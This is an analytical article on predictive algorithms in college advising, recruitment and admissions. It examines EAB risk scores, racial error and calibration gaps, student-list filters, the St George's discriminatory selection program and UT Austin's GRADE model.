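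Two assumptions affect both prices in opposite directions. Treating simple regression as free makes the prices too high, because somebody has to build and maintain it. Assuming that the vendor's model is as good as XGBoost, which a buyer usually can't confirm, may make them too low. The $300,000 may also cover appointment scheduling and messaging. Even so, $4,688 is a lot to pay for one more correctly flagged student, before anyone has called the student or knows whether the call helps.

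### Small colleges, old records and the pandemic

Small colleges have few past students to learn from, so they may consider using another institution's model. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, tested this at four public universities by predicting whether first-year students would return the next fall. They trained the models on data from before fall 2019 and tested them on fall 2019 data. When one university's model was used at another, it did clearly worse than the local model, trained on that university's own students, in three of 12 cases. The largest loss was 0.094 on the c-statistic. Averaging the predictions of the other three universities' models worked better, and the average was not distinguishable from the local model at any university.

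That last result is uncertain. The smallest university had about 1,000 training records, and its estimated difference of 0.025 in favor of the borrowed models has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. The largest university, with 30,000 records, had an equally wide margin because 98 percent of its students returned. The number of students who leave limits the precision of such a test, so a large college that loses few students can get as uncertain a result as a small one. In an earlier study that Gardner and colleagues describe, an early-alert model from a liberal arts college identified 85 percent of at-risk students there, but an average of 75 percent at four partner institutions.

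A college can also get more records by going further back, as EAB did with Georgia State's ten years of data. *When the Past Misleads* (2025) simulated the effect of using longer histories. They improved the predictions when nothing about the students changed, but the gains soon leveled off. They did little harm when only the mix of students changed. When the link between students' records and their outcomes changed, adding older data could make the predictions worse.

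The pandemic probably changed that link. New America's *Coronavirus Throws Predictive Algorithms Out for a Loop* noted that many colleges had adopted pass/no-pass grading, which disrupts models that rely on letter grades, and that students were using course websites differently. Gicheva, Edmunds and colleagues (2026) studied everyone who finished high school in North Carolina from 2015 to 2022 and enrolled at an in-state public college. Course success rose briefly at four-year institutions when the pandemic began, then fell for later cohorts at both two-year and four-year institutions. The declines persisted among several groups, including economically disadvantaged and academically weaker students. A model trained on pre-2020 cohorts will overestimate these students' chances of graduating if the same early record now leads to a degree less often.

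A college also cannot wait for normal data. If a model predicts six-year graduation, the newest cohort with complete outcomes at the end of 2026 is the one that entered in fall 2020, during the pandemic. Gardner and colleagues stopped at fall 2019 to avoid the pandemic, so their findings on borrowed models describe conditions that current students have not experienced.

Limited places can also make predictions less accurate. If a score predicts admission to a selective college, or to a nursing program with 80 seats, an applicant's outcome depends on who else applies. A GPA of 3.6 may be enough one year and too low the next, even if the admission rule stays the same. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, found that predictions of New York City high school admissions got worse as applicants became less like those in the training data.

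### Testing a model the vendor won't explain

Gardner and colleagues name Civitas, Starfish and Hobsons as firms that sell risk predictions without sharing the technical details of their models. A college can still test such a model by giving the vendor last year's student records as they stood in, say, week five, without the outcomes, and asking for a score for each student. The college knows who came back, so it can count the students the model wrongly flagged and those it missed.

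This test is more reliable than checking scores that advisors have already used, because their calls may have changed some of the outcomes. If the college used risk flags last year, it should run the test on a cohort from before it started using them.

Two additions make the test more informative. First, the vendor can retrain its model with one year of data left out and score the same students again, and the college can count how many flags change. Bird and her co-authors urge colleges to press vendors for this kind of information. Second, the college can use a plain GPA cut-off to flag the same number of students as the model did, then compare how many students on each list later left.

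## Checking errors by race and income

A model can be accurate for a college's students overall and still make more mistakes on one group. In March 2021 The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, made this a public issue by publishing risk data from universities that used EAB's Navigate.

### What the flags looked like

The reporter Todd Feathers used public records requests to get counts of flagged students from four public universities: Texas A&M, the University of Houston, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Navigate rated Black students "high risk" at up to four times the rate of White students, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). A follow-up story, The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*, put the range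 at two to four times. Nearly all the universities Feathers examined used race as an input to their models, and at several of them it was a "high impact predictor".

EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for Milwaukee defines a high impact predictor as any input responsible for more than 5 percent of the variation in scores among students at the same stage. Milwaukee has five models, one for each stage of a student's progress. Race is a high impact predictor for students who have not yet enrolled and for those on their first day. After that it is a minor input, while GPA and the number of credits a student is taking stay near the top. EAB's report of the same name (2020) for South Dakota State University lists race as a minor input at every stage. EAB also warns that because many inputs overlap, the list of high impact predictors can change when the company rebuilds a model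 on similar data.

An advisor could not have discovered any of this from the screen. EAB's guide for advisors lists the factors that can appear on a student's page, such as GPA trend and transfer status. Race isn't among them, and the guide says that some factors in a model may not be displayed. Representatives of Texas A&M, UMass Amherst and Milwaukee told The Markup that they did not know exactly how the software weighed race. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said that universities choose the variables themselves, and that EAB offers race as an option to draw attention to disparities and prod schools to act. Both accounts can be true, since the representatives who spoke to The Markup may not have been the people who approved the variables.

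The universities responded differently. Texas A&M stopped showing the scores to advisors and asked EAB for new models that did not use race. At UMass Amherst, one professor said the option to view scores seemed to have disappeared for some users, but another could still see them. A spokesperson would not say whether anything had changed. Houston made no changes. EAB told The Markup that its partner schools disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them.

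Feathers had also asked UMass Amherst for the reports that describe its model. The university replied that it did not have them, and EAB asked it to withhold them as trade secrets (correspondence in Feathers 2020, *UMass EAB data request*). An outsider could therefore count the flags but could not see how the model produced them.

### Why unequal flag rates are not enough

Comparing how often a model flags each group does not show whether the flags were wrong. If 30 percent of one group leave and 15 percent of another, a model that made no mistakes would flag the first group twice as often. To find errors, a college has to compare flags with what later happened to the students, which The Markup's records did not include.

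The ratio also depends on the threshold. The University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024) gives counts for all 56,763 of its degree-seeking undergraduates in spring 2024. By then EAB had renamed the risk level a "predicted support level", an estimate of how much support a student would need to graduate in their current major in four years, or three for transfer students. The table shows the share of each group labeled "high".

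| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 46% | 54% | 50% |
| Black | 52% | 69% | 59% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 62% | 54% |
| White | 43% | 59% | 50% |

Black students get the "high" label about 1.2 times as often as White students, far below the ratios that The Markup reported. But half of White students get the label, so the ratio could not have gone much above two even if the university had flagged every Black student. The gap between men and women is larger than the gap between Black and White students, and White men get the label more often than Black women.

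A student's major matters even more. 96 percent of pre-finance students have the label, compared with 24 percent of those already in the finance major. A racial gap could therefore come partly from which majors students choose and how quickly they get into them. It could also come from the model being wrong about some groups, and these records aren't enough to separate the two causes.

### Which students the models get wrong

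In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes. They used data on 15,244 students from a national survey that began with tenth-graders in 2002, and looked at those who attended four-year colleges. They predicted whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school, using 27 inputs that covered race, family background, grades, preparation for college and the student's high school.

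They trained four common types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two outcomes. They repeated this on 30 random splits of the data, each time training on 80 percent of the students and testing on the rest. All four were about equally accurate, with 77 percent of predictions correct on average. The table shows the random forest's errors, where a flag is a prediction of failure.

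| | Earned a degree | Graduates the model flagged | Non-graduates the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |

Among students who went on to graduate, the model wrongly predicted failure far more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White or Asian students. The errors in the last column are larger and in the opposite direction. Among students who never finished, the model wrongly predicted success for about two thirds of White students but only a third of Black students. A college that used these predictions to assign tutoring would have passed over most of the White students who needed it.

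Flags on Black students were more likely to be correct than flags on White students, even though Black graduates were more likely than White graduates to be wrongly flagged. Out of every 100 Black students, 44 did not graduate, and the model flagged about 30 of them. It also flagged about 11 of the 56 who did graduate, so nearly three quarters of its flags on Black students were correct. Out of every 100 White students, it correctly flagged about 10 and wrongly flagged about 9, so only about half of those flags were correct.

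The students in the data would have started college around 2004, before any college could buy Navigate, and grades, aid and admissions have changed since. The inputs are mostly what a college knows before a student arrives, so the results apply more to scores for new students than to scores for juniors. The study also used a single national model, while vendors sell models fitted to one university's records. Results for Black and Hispanic students varied more from one random split to the next because the survey had fewer of them. The finding about which groups are falsely flagged more often is better supported, since most of the earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues review found the same thing with other data.

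### The same score, a different risk

In the working paper *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023; final version 2025), Bird, Castleman and Song reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They again studied Virginia's community colleges and built two logistic regression models that did not use race. The first predicted whether a student would get a C or better in a particular course. It was trained on 4.4 million course enrollments from spring 2014 to fall 2018 and tested on about 750,000 from 2019. The second predicted whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years.

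They checked calibration by sorting the test students into narrow bands of predicted score and comparing the success rates of Black and White students in each band. In the course model, White students succeeded more often in nearly every band. If a college had offered help to the 30 percent of students with the lowest scores, 53.8 percent of the White students selected would have passed anyway, compared with 47.2 percent of the Black students. In the degree model the gap was small, at 4.1 percent for White students and 3.4 percent for Black students.

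To express this as a number of students, Bird and colleagues simulated a correction. They selected everyone who scored below a threshold and compared the success rates of the Black and White students in that group. If the Black students did worse, they added the Black student with the next lowest score, dropped the selected White student with the highest score, and repeated this until the rates matched. For the lowest tenth of course scores, the corrected list had 23.3 percent more Black students and 14 percent fewer White students. The share of all Black students who were on the list rose from 14.1 to 17.3 percent.

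The 23.3 percent probably overstates the miscalibration. The procedure compares averages for everyone below the threshold, and these averages can differ even when the score is right for both groups. For example, if half the selected Black students have a true score of 20 and half have 40, while a quarter of the selected White students have 20 and three quarters have 40, the averages are 30 and 35. The procedure would then start swapping students even though no score is wrong. The comparison within narrow bands doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the course model was too optimistic about Black students.

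The size of the correction also depends on where the college sets the threshold. In the degree model, the simulated correction was nearly four times as large for the lowest tenth of scores as for the lowest half, where it increased the number of Black students by only 4.4 percent. A college that changes its threshold has to check its model again.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether models are too harsh or too lenient on Black students. Bird and colleagues point out that their results would have agreed with the earlier research if they had used its measures. An invented university with two groups of 1,000 students shows how this happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, its model gives only two scores, and the university flags everyone with the lower one.

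| | Flagged | Flagged students who fail | Unflagged students who fail | False flags among students who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 100 (50%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| Group B | 500 | 300 (60%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 200 of 625 (32%) |

Among students who go on to succeed, the model wrongly flags 32 percent in Group B and 12 percent in Group A, so by this measure it is too harsh on Group B. But students in Group B also fail more often than students in Group A with the same score (60 percent against 50 at the lower score, and 15 percent against 10 at the higher score), so by this measure the model is too lenient on Group B.

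To try to fix the scores, the university could move the 188 riskiest unflagged students in Group B to the lower score. If 44 of them went on to fail, the scores would mean the same thing in both groups, with half of the flagged students and a tenth of the unflagged ones failing. But Group B would then have 344 false flags, which is 55 percent of its successful students.

It could instead aim for equal rates of false flags. Suppose it flagged only the 250 riskiest students in Group B, 175 of whom fail. The other 75 are false flags, or 12 percent of the group's successful students, the same as in Group A. The number of missed students in Group B would then rise from 75 to 200, because fixing either problem makes the other worse.

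A formula shows that the conflict is general. Let p be the share of a group that fails, V the share of its flagged students who fail, and M the share of its failing students whom the model misses. For every correct flag there are (1 − V) ÷ V false ones. Counting the correct flags and dividing the false ones by the number of students who succeed gives:

share of successful students with a false flag = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − V) ÷ V × (1 − M)

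For Group A this is 0.18 ÷ 0.82 × 1 × 0.56 = 0.12, and for Group B it is 0.375 ÷ 0.625 × 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.32. If V and M are the same in both groups, the group with the higher failure rate must have a larger share of its successful students falsely flagged, unless the model makes no false flags or flags none of the students who fail. In Virginia, 22 percent of Black students and 39 percent of White students earned a credential within six years, so apart from those exceptions, no model could have been fair by every measure.

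### When a flag helps and when it harms

The right measure depends on what happens to a flagged student. When a flag brings a tutor or a grant, a false flag wastes some staff time, while a missed student gets no help. The college should then check whether students at equal risk are equally likely to get the offer. The invented university does not meet that standard for Group B, because Group B's unflagged students are one and a half times as likely to fail as Group A's.

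When a flag keeps a student out of a nursing program, or leads an advisor to suggest an easier major, the harm falls on students who would have succeeded. In these cases the false-flag rate matters most, and it is also high for Group B.

Bird and colleagues chose calibration because colleges mostly say they use these scores to offer help. They also note that the same miscalibration would favor Black students if a college used the degree model to pick students for an honors program, because Black students with the highest scores graduated less often than White students with the same scores. Their argument assumes that the students most likely to fail should get help first. If the students at highest risk gain little from advising, as in the earlier example of twenty students, correcting the calibration would give Group B more advising places without necessarily keeping more of its students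 enrolled.

The same risk rating can be used to offer students help or to steer them away from a major. Advisors at the universities in The Markup's investigation could use a high-risk rating to decide whom to call. The same software had a feature, Major Explorer, that showed how a student's risk would fall in another major. Faculty members told The Markup that this encouraged them to steer high-risk students away from math and science. *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, quotes Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. She accepted that a college might use race with the best of intentions, but said it takes "very, very few steps" to get from there to further harm.

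Bird and her co-authors write in Education Next that being labeled "at risk" could worsen doubts that students from underrepresented groups already have about succeeding in college. If so, false flags matter somewhat even when they lead only to a friendly phone call. A college can limit the damage by keeping the word "risk" out of the call and barring the use of the flag in decisions about majors. With those rules in place, calibration is the sensible first check. Without them, the college needs to check both calibration and error rates by group, and should expect the two to conflict.

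### Taking race out of the model

Texas A&M's remedy was to drop race as an input. This usually changes the predictions much less than people expect. When analysts retrain the model without race, the weights on the remaining inputs change, and many of those inputs differ by race. In the Virginia course model, nine of the ten most important inputs had different averages for Black and White students, and in the degree model seven of the ten did. Black students' cumulative GPAs were on average 15 to 20 percent lower than White students'. Iris Palmer of New America told The Markup that an algorithm can predict race from combinations of inputs such as zip code, high school and family income.

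Several studies found that including demographic inputs had little effect on accuracy. In the six-model comparison of Virginia's community colleges, leaving them all out changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. Gándara and colleagues describe a study of dropout prediction at a large research university in which racial gaps largely persisted whether or not the model used race and similar attributes. Including these attributes left accuracy unchanged and made the errors only modestly more equal.

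Adding race to a model can still change its calibration. In Virginia, the effect differed between the course and degree models, though the same research team tested both on the same students' records. Adding race to the course model greatly reduced miscalibration, especially among the lowest scores. Adding it to the degree model made miscalibration slightly worse, and training separate degree models for Black and White students made it much worse at the thresholds a college would use.

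The two models behaved differently because they gave race different weights. In the course model, the weight for being Black was −0.3, which would lower a student's score from 50 to about 43. The other inputs had evidently left out something related to both race and passing, and race stood in for it. In the degree model, the weight was −0.03, which would lower the same score only to 49 and may be due to chance.

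So removing race could have improved the calibration of Texas A&M's scores, worsened it or left it unchanged. Finding out requires comparing the old and new scores with outcomes for each group. This comparison matters most for new students, because race was a high-impact predictor at Milwaukee only before students had college grades, and miscalibration in Virginia was more than twice as large for first-term students as for returning students.

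Adding race improved the Virginia course model by lowering Black students' scores, which puts more of them on the list for help. A college that added race to improve calibration would be giving students lower scores because they are Black, even if its purpose was to offer help, and an advisor who saw only the score would not know it.

### Trying to correct the models

Gándara and colleagues tested four existing techniques for reducing these gaps. The simplest, reweighting, makes some past students count for more during training. If 70 percent of all students graduate but only 56 percent of Black students do, each Black graduate counts as 0.70 ÷ 0.56 = 1.25 students. Reweighting barely helped, and Gándara and colleagues conclude that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the data was not a main source of the errors.

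A technique called the disparate impact remover instead adjusts the inputs that differ by race until the groups' values overlap. For example, the middle-scoring Black student and the middle-scoring White student on a test end up with the same adjusted score. This reduced the gaps for every disadvantaged group, most of all for Black students, and brought false-flag rates closer together, but it did not make the groups' predicted success rates equal.

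The other two techniques alter the training. Exponentiated gradient reduction adds a fairness rule and repeatedly adjusts the weight on each student's record to bring the model closer to meeting it. It was the most effective of the four and narrowed the gaps on all the measures in the study, though it cut false flags more for Hispanic students than for Black students. The meta fair classifier trains a second model to correct the first one's predictions. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in predicted success rates, and its results varied more from one split of the data to the next.

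The first three techniques lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percent. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because making a model obey an extra rule normally lowers accuracy. A college should confirm that gain on its own students before paying for the classifier.

No technique closed the gaps. Hadis Anahideh, a co-author, told Education Week (2024) that there "isn't one unique solution" to the bias. Part of the difficulty is that the researchers had to sort everyone into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group to use the techniques. Putting Black, Hispanic and multiracial students together hides differences among them, and a correction that works for the combined group can leave one of the three groups no better off. Gándara and colleagues also left out techniques that change predictions after training, such as setting a different threshold for each race,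 which they consider more controversial and less likely to be used in education.

The formula above also suggests that when groups graduate at different rates, a correction that makes one measure equal will usually leave another unequal. A college therefore has to decide which measure to equalize before it chooses a technique.

Better data may reduce miscalibration more than better techniques. In Virginia, Bird and colleagues found that neither training on equal numbers of Black and other students nor giving Black students' records more weight removed the miscalibration. The reweighting result agrees with what Gándara and colleagues found. Separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programs mostly showed similar miscalibration, so students' choices of course or program do not explain it.

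Short records explain some of the difference in errors between Black and White students. Colleges have little data on first-term students, and Black students in the test data were more likely than White students to be in their first term, by 17 percent in the course model and 25 percent in the degree model. But the models were also less accurate for Black students generally, with c-statistics 3 percent lower in the course model and 1.5 percent lower in the degree model. The researchers tried to narrow that gap with little success, and they conclude that the data colleges record are less predictive of success for Black students. Anahideh made a similar point about admission test scores, which are closely tied to race but can predict degree completion less accurately for Black and Hispanic students.

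Bird and colleagues suggest adding high school transcripts, surveys of new students or activity on course websites. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and transcripts from high schools that offer few advanced courses could introduce a new bias.

### Income, disability and first-generation students

There is much less evidence on other groups. Gándara and colleagues use family income and similar facts as inputs but compare errors only by race, and Bird and colleagues compare only Black and White students. EAB's report for Milwaukee gives separate accuracy results for transfer students, students with different numbers of credits and two GPA bands. It gives none for racial groups, low-income students or students whose parents did not finish college, although all five Milwaukee models use first-generation status as an input. Wisconsin's dropout scores for high school students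 also use income and race, and they flag Black and Latino students far more often than others, according to The Markup.

The number of credits a student is taking this term is a high-impact predictor in four of the five Milwaukee models. A student who takes three courses instead of five because of a disability, or because she works thirty hours a week, may get the same low score as a student who is losing interest. A college can check whether that score is too low by using its own records to see how many such students stay.

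Bird and colleagues point out that a college needs only the raw scores and the students' later outcomes for this check. The easiest marker of income is whether a student received a Pell grant, although low-income students who never applied for aid will end up in the wrong group. Suppose a college flags students who score below 70, and 600 students scored between 70 and 80. Of the 200 with Pell grants, 136 returned, or 68 percent. Of the other 400, 312 returned, or 78 percent. Together they returned at a rate of about 75 percent, as the scores predicted, but the Pell recipients' rate was low enough that they should have been flagged.

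The ten-point gap in this example has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is only just large enough to rule out chance. If the smaller group were 50 students registered with the disability office, with the same return rates, the margin would be about 14 points and the college could not tell a real gap from chance. Students who have a disability but never register would also count in the comparison group, which makes any gap look smaller. When UMass Amherst answered Feathers's request, it withheld every count of 20 or fewer to protect students' privacy, and it could not break the flags down by race and major at all. A college checking its own scores can use the small counts internally, and it can combine three or four years of students if the model and the threshold stayed the same.

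## Scoring applicants for recruitment and admission

A college can check an advising score because it later learns which students stayed. It often can't check an applicant's score this way, because it never sees the grades a rejected applicant would have earned and has no record of a high school student whose name it didn't buy. Errors can therefore last for years, and most known cases were found because an employee, a reporter or a researcher examined the system itself.

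Colleges score or filter people at several stages before they enroll, and applicants see little of it.

| Stage | What the score or filter decides | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Buying names | Whether the college writes to a student at all | Mail from some colleges, nothing from others |
| Tracking interest | Who gets an advertisement or a recruiter's time | A message that can look like neutral advice |
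| Predicting yield | How much to spend on each person and how many to admit | A postcard or a brochure, and later an aid offer |
| Reading the file | How closely staff read the application | A decision |

### The names colleges buy

The College Board, which runs the SAT admission test, began selling lists of prospective students in 1972, and ACT, its main competitor, sells them too. A buyer sets filters, such as test score ranges and zip codes, and receives a spreadsheet with one row for each matching student. In a survey of clients of the consulting firm RNL, 86 percent of public colleges said they bought names, and four in five of those bought more than 50,000 a year.

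Some filters are predictions. ACT's "Enrollment Predictor" lets a college select students by their estimated chance of enrolling there. The College Board's "Segment" filter sorts all U.S. census tracts into 33 clusters and all high schools into 29, based partly on where earlier students went to college.

Jaquette and Salazar (2024), in *A Sociological Analysis of Structural Racism in “Student List” Lead Generation Products*, investigated whom these filters exclude. They first simulated the College Board's product using a national survey of students who were in ninth grade in 2009. Their sample of 16,530 represents about 4.2 million students. They applied one filter at a time and compared the students it kept with those it dropped.

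| Filter | Hispanic share of students kept | Hispanic share of students dropped | Black share of students kept | Black share of students dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took an entrance exam | 17% | 26% | 12% | 15% |
| Scored above 1000 | 12% | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| Scored above 1200 | 9% | 23% | 4% | 14% |

Among students who scored above 1400, 5 percent were Hispanic, and the share who were Black rounded to zero. Filtering by neighborhood income had a similar but weaker effect. When the filter kept only students from the richest tenth of zip codes, Black students were 8 percent of those kept and 15 percent of those dropped.

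Combining filters can defeat the purpose of one of them. A college buying names to reach poorer students might select the poorest fifth of zip codes, where 31 percent of the students are Hispanic and 27 percent are Black. If it also requires a 3.0 GPA and an entrance exam score above 1050, those shares fall to 9 and 7 percent, and 72 percent of the remaining students are White. The college would not notice, because the spreadsheet it receives contains only the students who passed every filter.

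Jaquette and Salazar then used public records requests to obtain 830 orders that 14 public universities placed from 2016 to 2020. One research university had bought 131,562 names in eight orders that combined Segment with minimum grades and test scores. In the New York area, 1 percent of the students on its lists were Black and 8 percent were Hispanic, compared with 26 and 34 percent of public high school students there. These students lived in zip codes with an average income of $153,000, compared with $91,000 for the whole area. Other orders sought women interested in science and engineering. Of the 821 New York students a university found through SAT scores and intended majors, one was Hispanic and none was Black. Orders that instead used scores on Advanced Placement science and math exams produced a list that was 11 percent Hispanic and 3 percent Black.

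These comparisons can't show how much the Segment filter added, because the eight orders also required SAT scores of at least 1220, while the comparison group is every public high school student in the area. The score cutoff alone could account for much of the gap. The simulation describes students who applied to college before many colleges stopped requiring tests, and it cannot remove students who declined to share their names. But it shows that ordinary filters, applied together, exclude far more Black and Hispanic students than a buyer would guess from any one of them.

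Being left off a list matters because the lists seem to lead students to apply and enroll. Jaquette and Salazar describe a College Board study in which 41.1 percent of SAT takers who let colleges buy their names went on to a four-year college, compared with 32.8 percent of similar students who did not opt in, though students who opt in may simply be keener to attend college. A second study avoided this problem by using a natural experiment in list purchases. It found that students were more likely to apply to and enroll at a college that bought their names, and that the effect was larger for Black, Hispanic and low-income students.

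The College Board has answered its critics by pointing out that colleges using its search agree not to discriminate against any group, according to Georgetown University's *How do student lists used for college recruitment shape access*. That rule is easier to apply to a deliberate exclusion than to a zip code filter whose effect the buyer never sees. In June 2025, two years after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, the company removed its race and ethnicity filters, as it announced in *Important Update to Our Search Program*. A college can therefore no longer offset a high test score cutoff by buying a separate list of Black or Hispanic students with a lower cutoff. It can still map which high schools in its region have no students on its list, as Jaquette and Salazar did.

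### Tracking interest and predicting yield

Colleges also target messages based on what students do online. Naviance is software that high schools use for college planning and applications. More than 10 million students have accounts, and some high schools require it. Students use it to look up colleges and see how well they match, and they receive messages about colleges that might suit them. *College Prep Software Naviance Is Selling Advertising Access to Millions of Students*, an investigation by The Markup, found that some of these messages are paid advertisements. Students told the reporters they were confused to hear from colleges they had shown no interest in.

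Contracts obtained by The Markup show that colleges could target advertisements on Naviance by race, state and the other colleges a student had researched. In August 2021 the University of California San Diego signed a $142,000 contract that included advertising to "racial or ethnic minorities" in California who had used Naviance to research the University of Southern California, Arizona State or UC Irvine. In 2015 the University of Kansas paid for a year of advertising only to White students in Kansas, Texas and Minnesota. PowerSchool, which now owns Naviance, told The Markup that targeting by race had ended in 2019, but the San Diego contract contradicts this. Students had no reason to think that researching a college would affect which advertisements they saw.

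Once a college has a student's name, it can use a yield model to decide how much to spend on recruiting her. Jaquette and Salazar write that such predictions help colleges decide whether to send a student a $7 brochure or a 50-cent postcard.

Recruitment scoring can easily start a feedback effect. Suppose students in two towns are equally interested in a college, and in both towns 2 percent enroll after getting a postcard and 4 percent after getting a brochure. For years the college has sent brochures to the first town and postcards to the second, so its records show 4 percent of the first town's students enrolling and 2 percent of the second's. A model trained on those records gives the first town's students higher scores, the college keeps sending them the brochures, and next year's results match the predictions. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the difference between the towns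 comes entirely from the college's mailings.

The college could find this out by sending brochures to a random half of 2,400 students in the second town. About 48 of the students who received them would enroll, compared with 24 of the others, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The test would cost an extra $7,800.

After admission, colleges add up the individual predictions to forecast class size, and they use the same predictions in deciding how large a grant to offer. If a college admits 4,000 applicants with an average predicted chance of 25 percent, it expects 1,000 freshmen. If applicants decide independently, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 55 students. If the predictions are 2 percentage points too high for everyone, 80 fewer students will enroll on average. This error does not change the c-statistic, so a college that plans housing and budgets from a yield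 model should check calibration first.

### St George's: a program that copied its staff

Some institutions have used models built to imitate earlier admissions decisions for part of their application review. Such a model predicts the committee's decision rather than the applicant's later success, so a perfectly accurate one would repeat every prejudice that shaped the committee's choices.

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member who assessed applications, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. He studied how his colleagues chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection. This account comes from *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry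 and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial on the findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race discrimination law.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. Collier (2020) recounts in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then had Evans change the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would have got an interview and the second would have been rejected.

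IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* puts the penalties at 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. It says the points were subtracted, which doesn't fit Collier's account of the scale, but the two penalties add up to the 18-point difference between his two scores.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the commission, which found that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their race or sex. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*St George's Medical School*, 1988), the commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. The school offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected.

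Several checks had failed before then. The school trusted the program because its results correlated highly with the panel's, but the correlation was high partly because the program reproduced the panel's discrimination. Without the penalties, the program would have looked less accurate. A senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised the problem in 1984, his manager told him to keep it confidential.

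Comparing St George's with its competitors would not have helped either. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so it looked better than average. Lowry and Macpherson explain that such figures are of little use without the corresponding share among applicants, which nobody recorded. The commission therefore recommended asking applicants about their race. It also recommended that staff who use a selection program find out what is in it, and that no single person control any stage of selection.

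Collier's test, changing one field and scoring the same applicant again, takes a minute and needs no statistics. It detects only the effect of facts that the program uses directly, so it would miss a model that penalizes women by marking down applicants from women's colleges.

### GRADE: a doctoral program's past decisions

At the University of Texas at Austin, applications to the computer science doctoral program grew from about 250 in 2000 to nearly 650 in 2012, while the number of faculty available to read them stayed about the same. In response, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built GRADE. It is a logistic regression, like Nora's formula, trained on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit an applicant. The inputs were grades, test scores, research area, preferred adviser, universities attended and the words in recommendation letters. GRADE turned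 each prediction into a score from 0 to 5, the scale that human reviewers used, and listed the applicant's two strongest and two weakest points.

In 2013 the score determined how much attention each of the 588 applicants got.

| GRADE score | Applicants | What the first reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Review the file in full |
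| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about a fifth of that. Reviewers doing a check were supposed to look for things the model could not use, such as publications and awards, and to review the full file if they disagreed with the score. Another 103 applications near the borderline went to a second round. The committee still made every decision, but it decided on 362 applicants after a single check.

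GRADE's predictions agreed with the committee's decisions for 87.1 percent of applicants. The committee rejected 496 of the 588, so a model that rejected everyone would have agreed with it 84.4 percent of the time, and GRADE matched the committee on only about 16 more applicants. GRADE did better at its main task, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But the reviewers had seen the scores before they decided, which may explain part of the agreement. The published accuracy figures are from 2013, although the previous year's decisions would have been a cleaner test because that committee had not seen the scores.

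Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut reviewing time by 74 percent, from 549 hours to 145. The 145 hours leave out 150 full reviews that committee members did against instructions. At 20 minutes each, those reviews bring the total to 195 hours and the saving down to 64 percent.

The past admission record of the applicant's last university was one of GRADE's most heavily weighted inputs. GRADE began with an assumed admission rate for an unfamiliar university and moved it toward the actual rate as applications accumulated. If the starting assumption counts as one admission among ten applicants, a university that has since sent 20 applicants, six of whom the committee admitted, gets (1 + 6) ÷ (10 + 20), or 23 percent. One that has sent 20 with no admissions gets 1 ÷ 30, or 3 percent, and an unknown one stays at 10 percent. The next applicant from the second university starts at a disadvantage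 because of how the committee judged other people. If her low score leads to a four-minute check and a rejection, the university's figure falls again the next time the department retrains the model.

GRADE gave no weight to gender, ethnicity or national origin when Waters and Miikkulainen included them as possible inputs, and they took this as evidence that the department admitted students on academic merit. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because their training method penalizes every weight to keep the formula short. It kept only 58 of 427 possible inputs, and an input that overlaps with others can easily drop out. A zero for gender means that gender added too little to a prediction already based on the applicant's university, test scores and letters. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed raised concerns about those inputs, saying that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically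 Black universities, and that recommenders tend to describe women in different words. In GRADE, "best", "award" and "research" in a letter favored admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" favored rejection.

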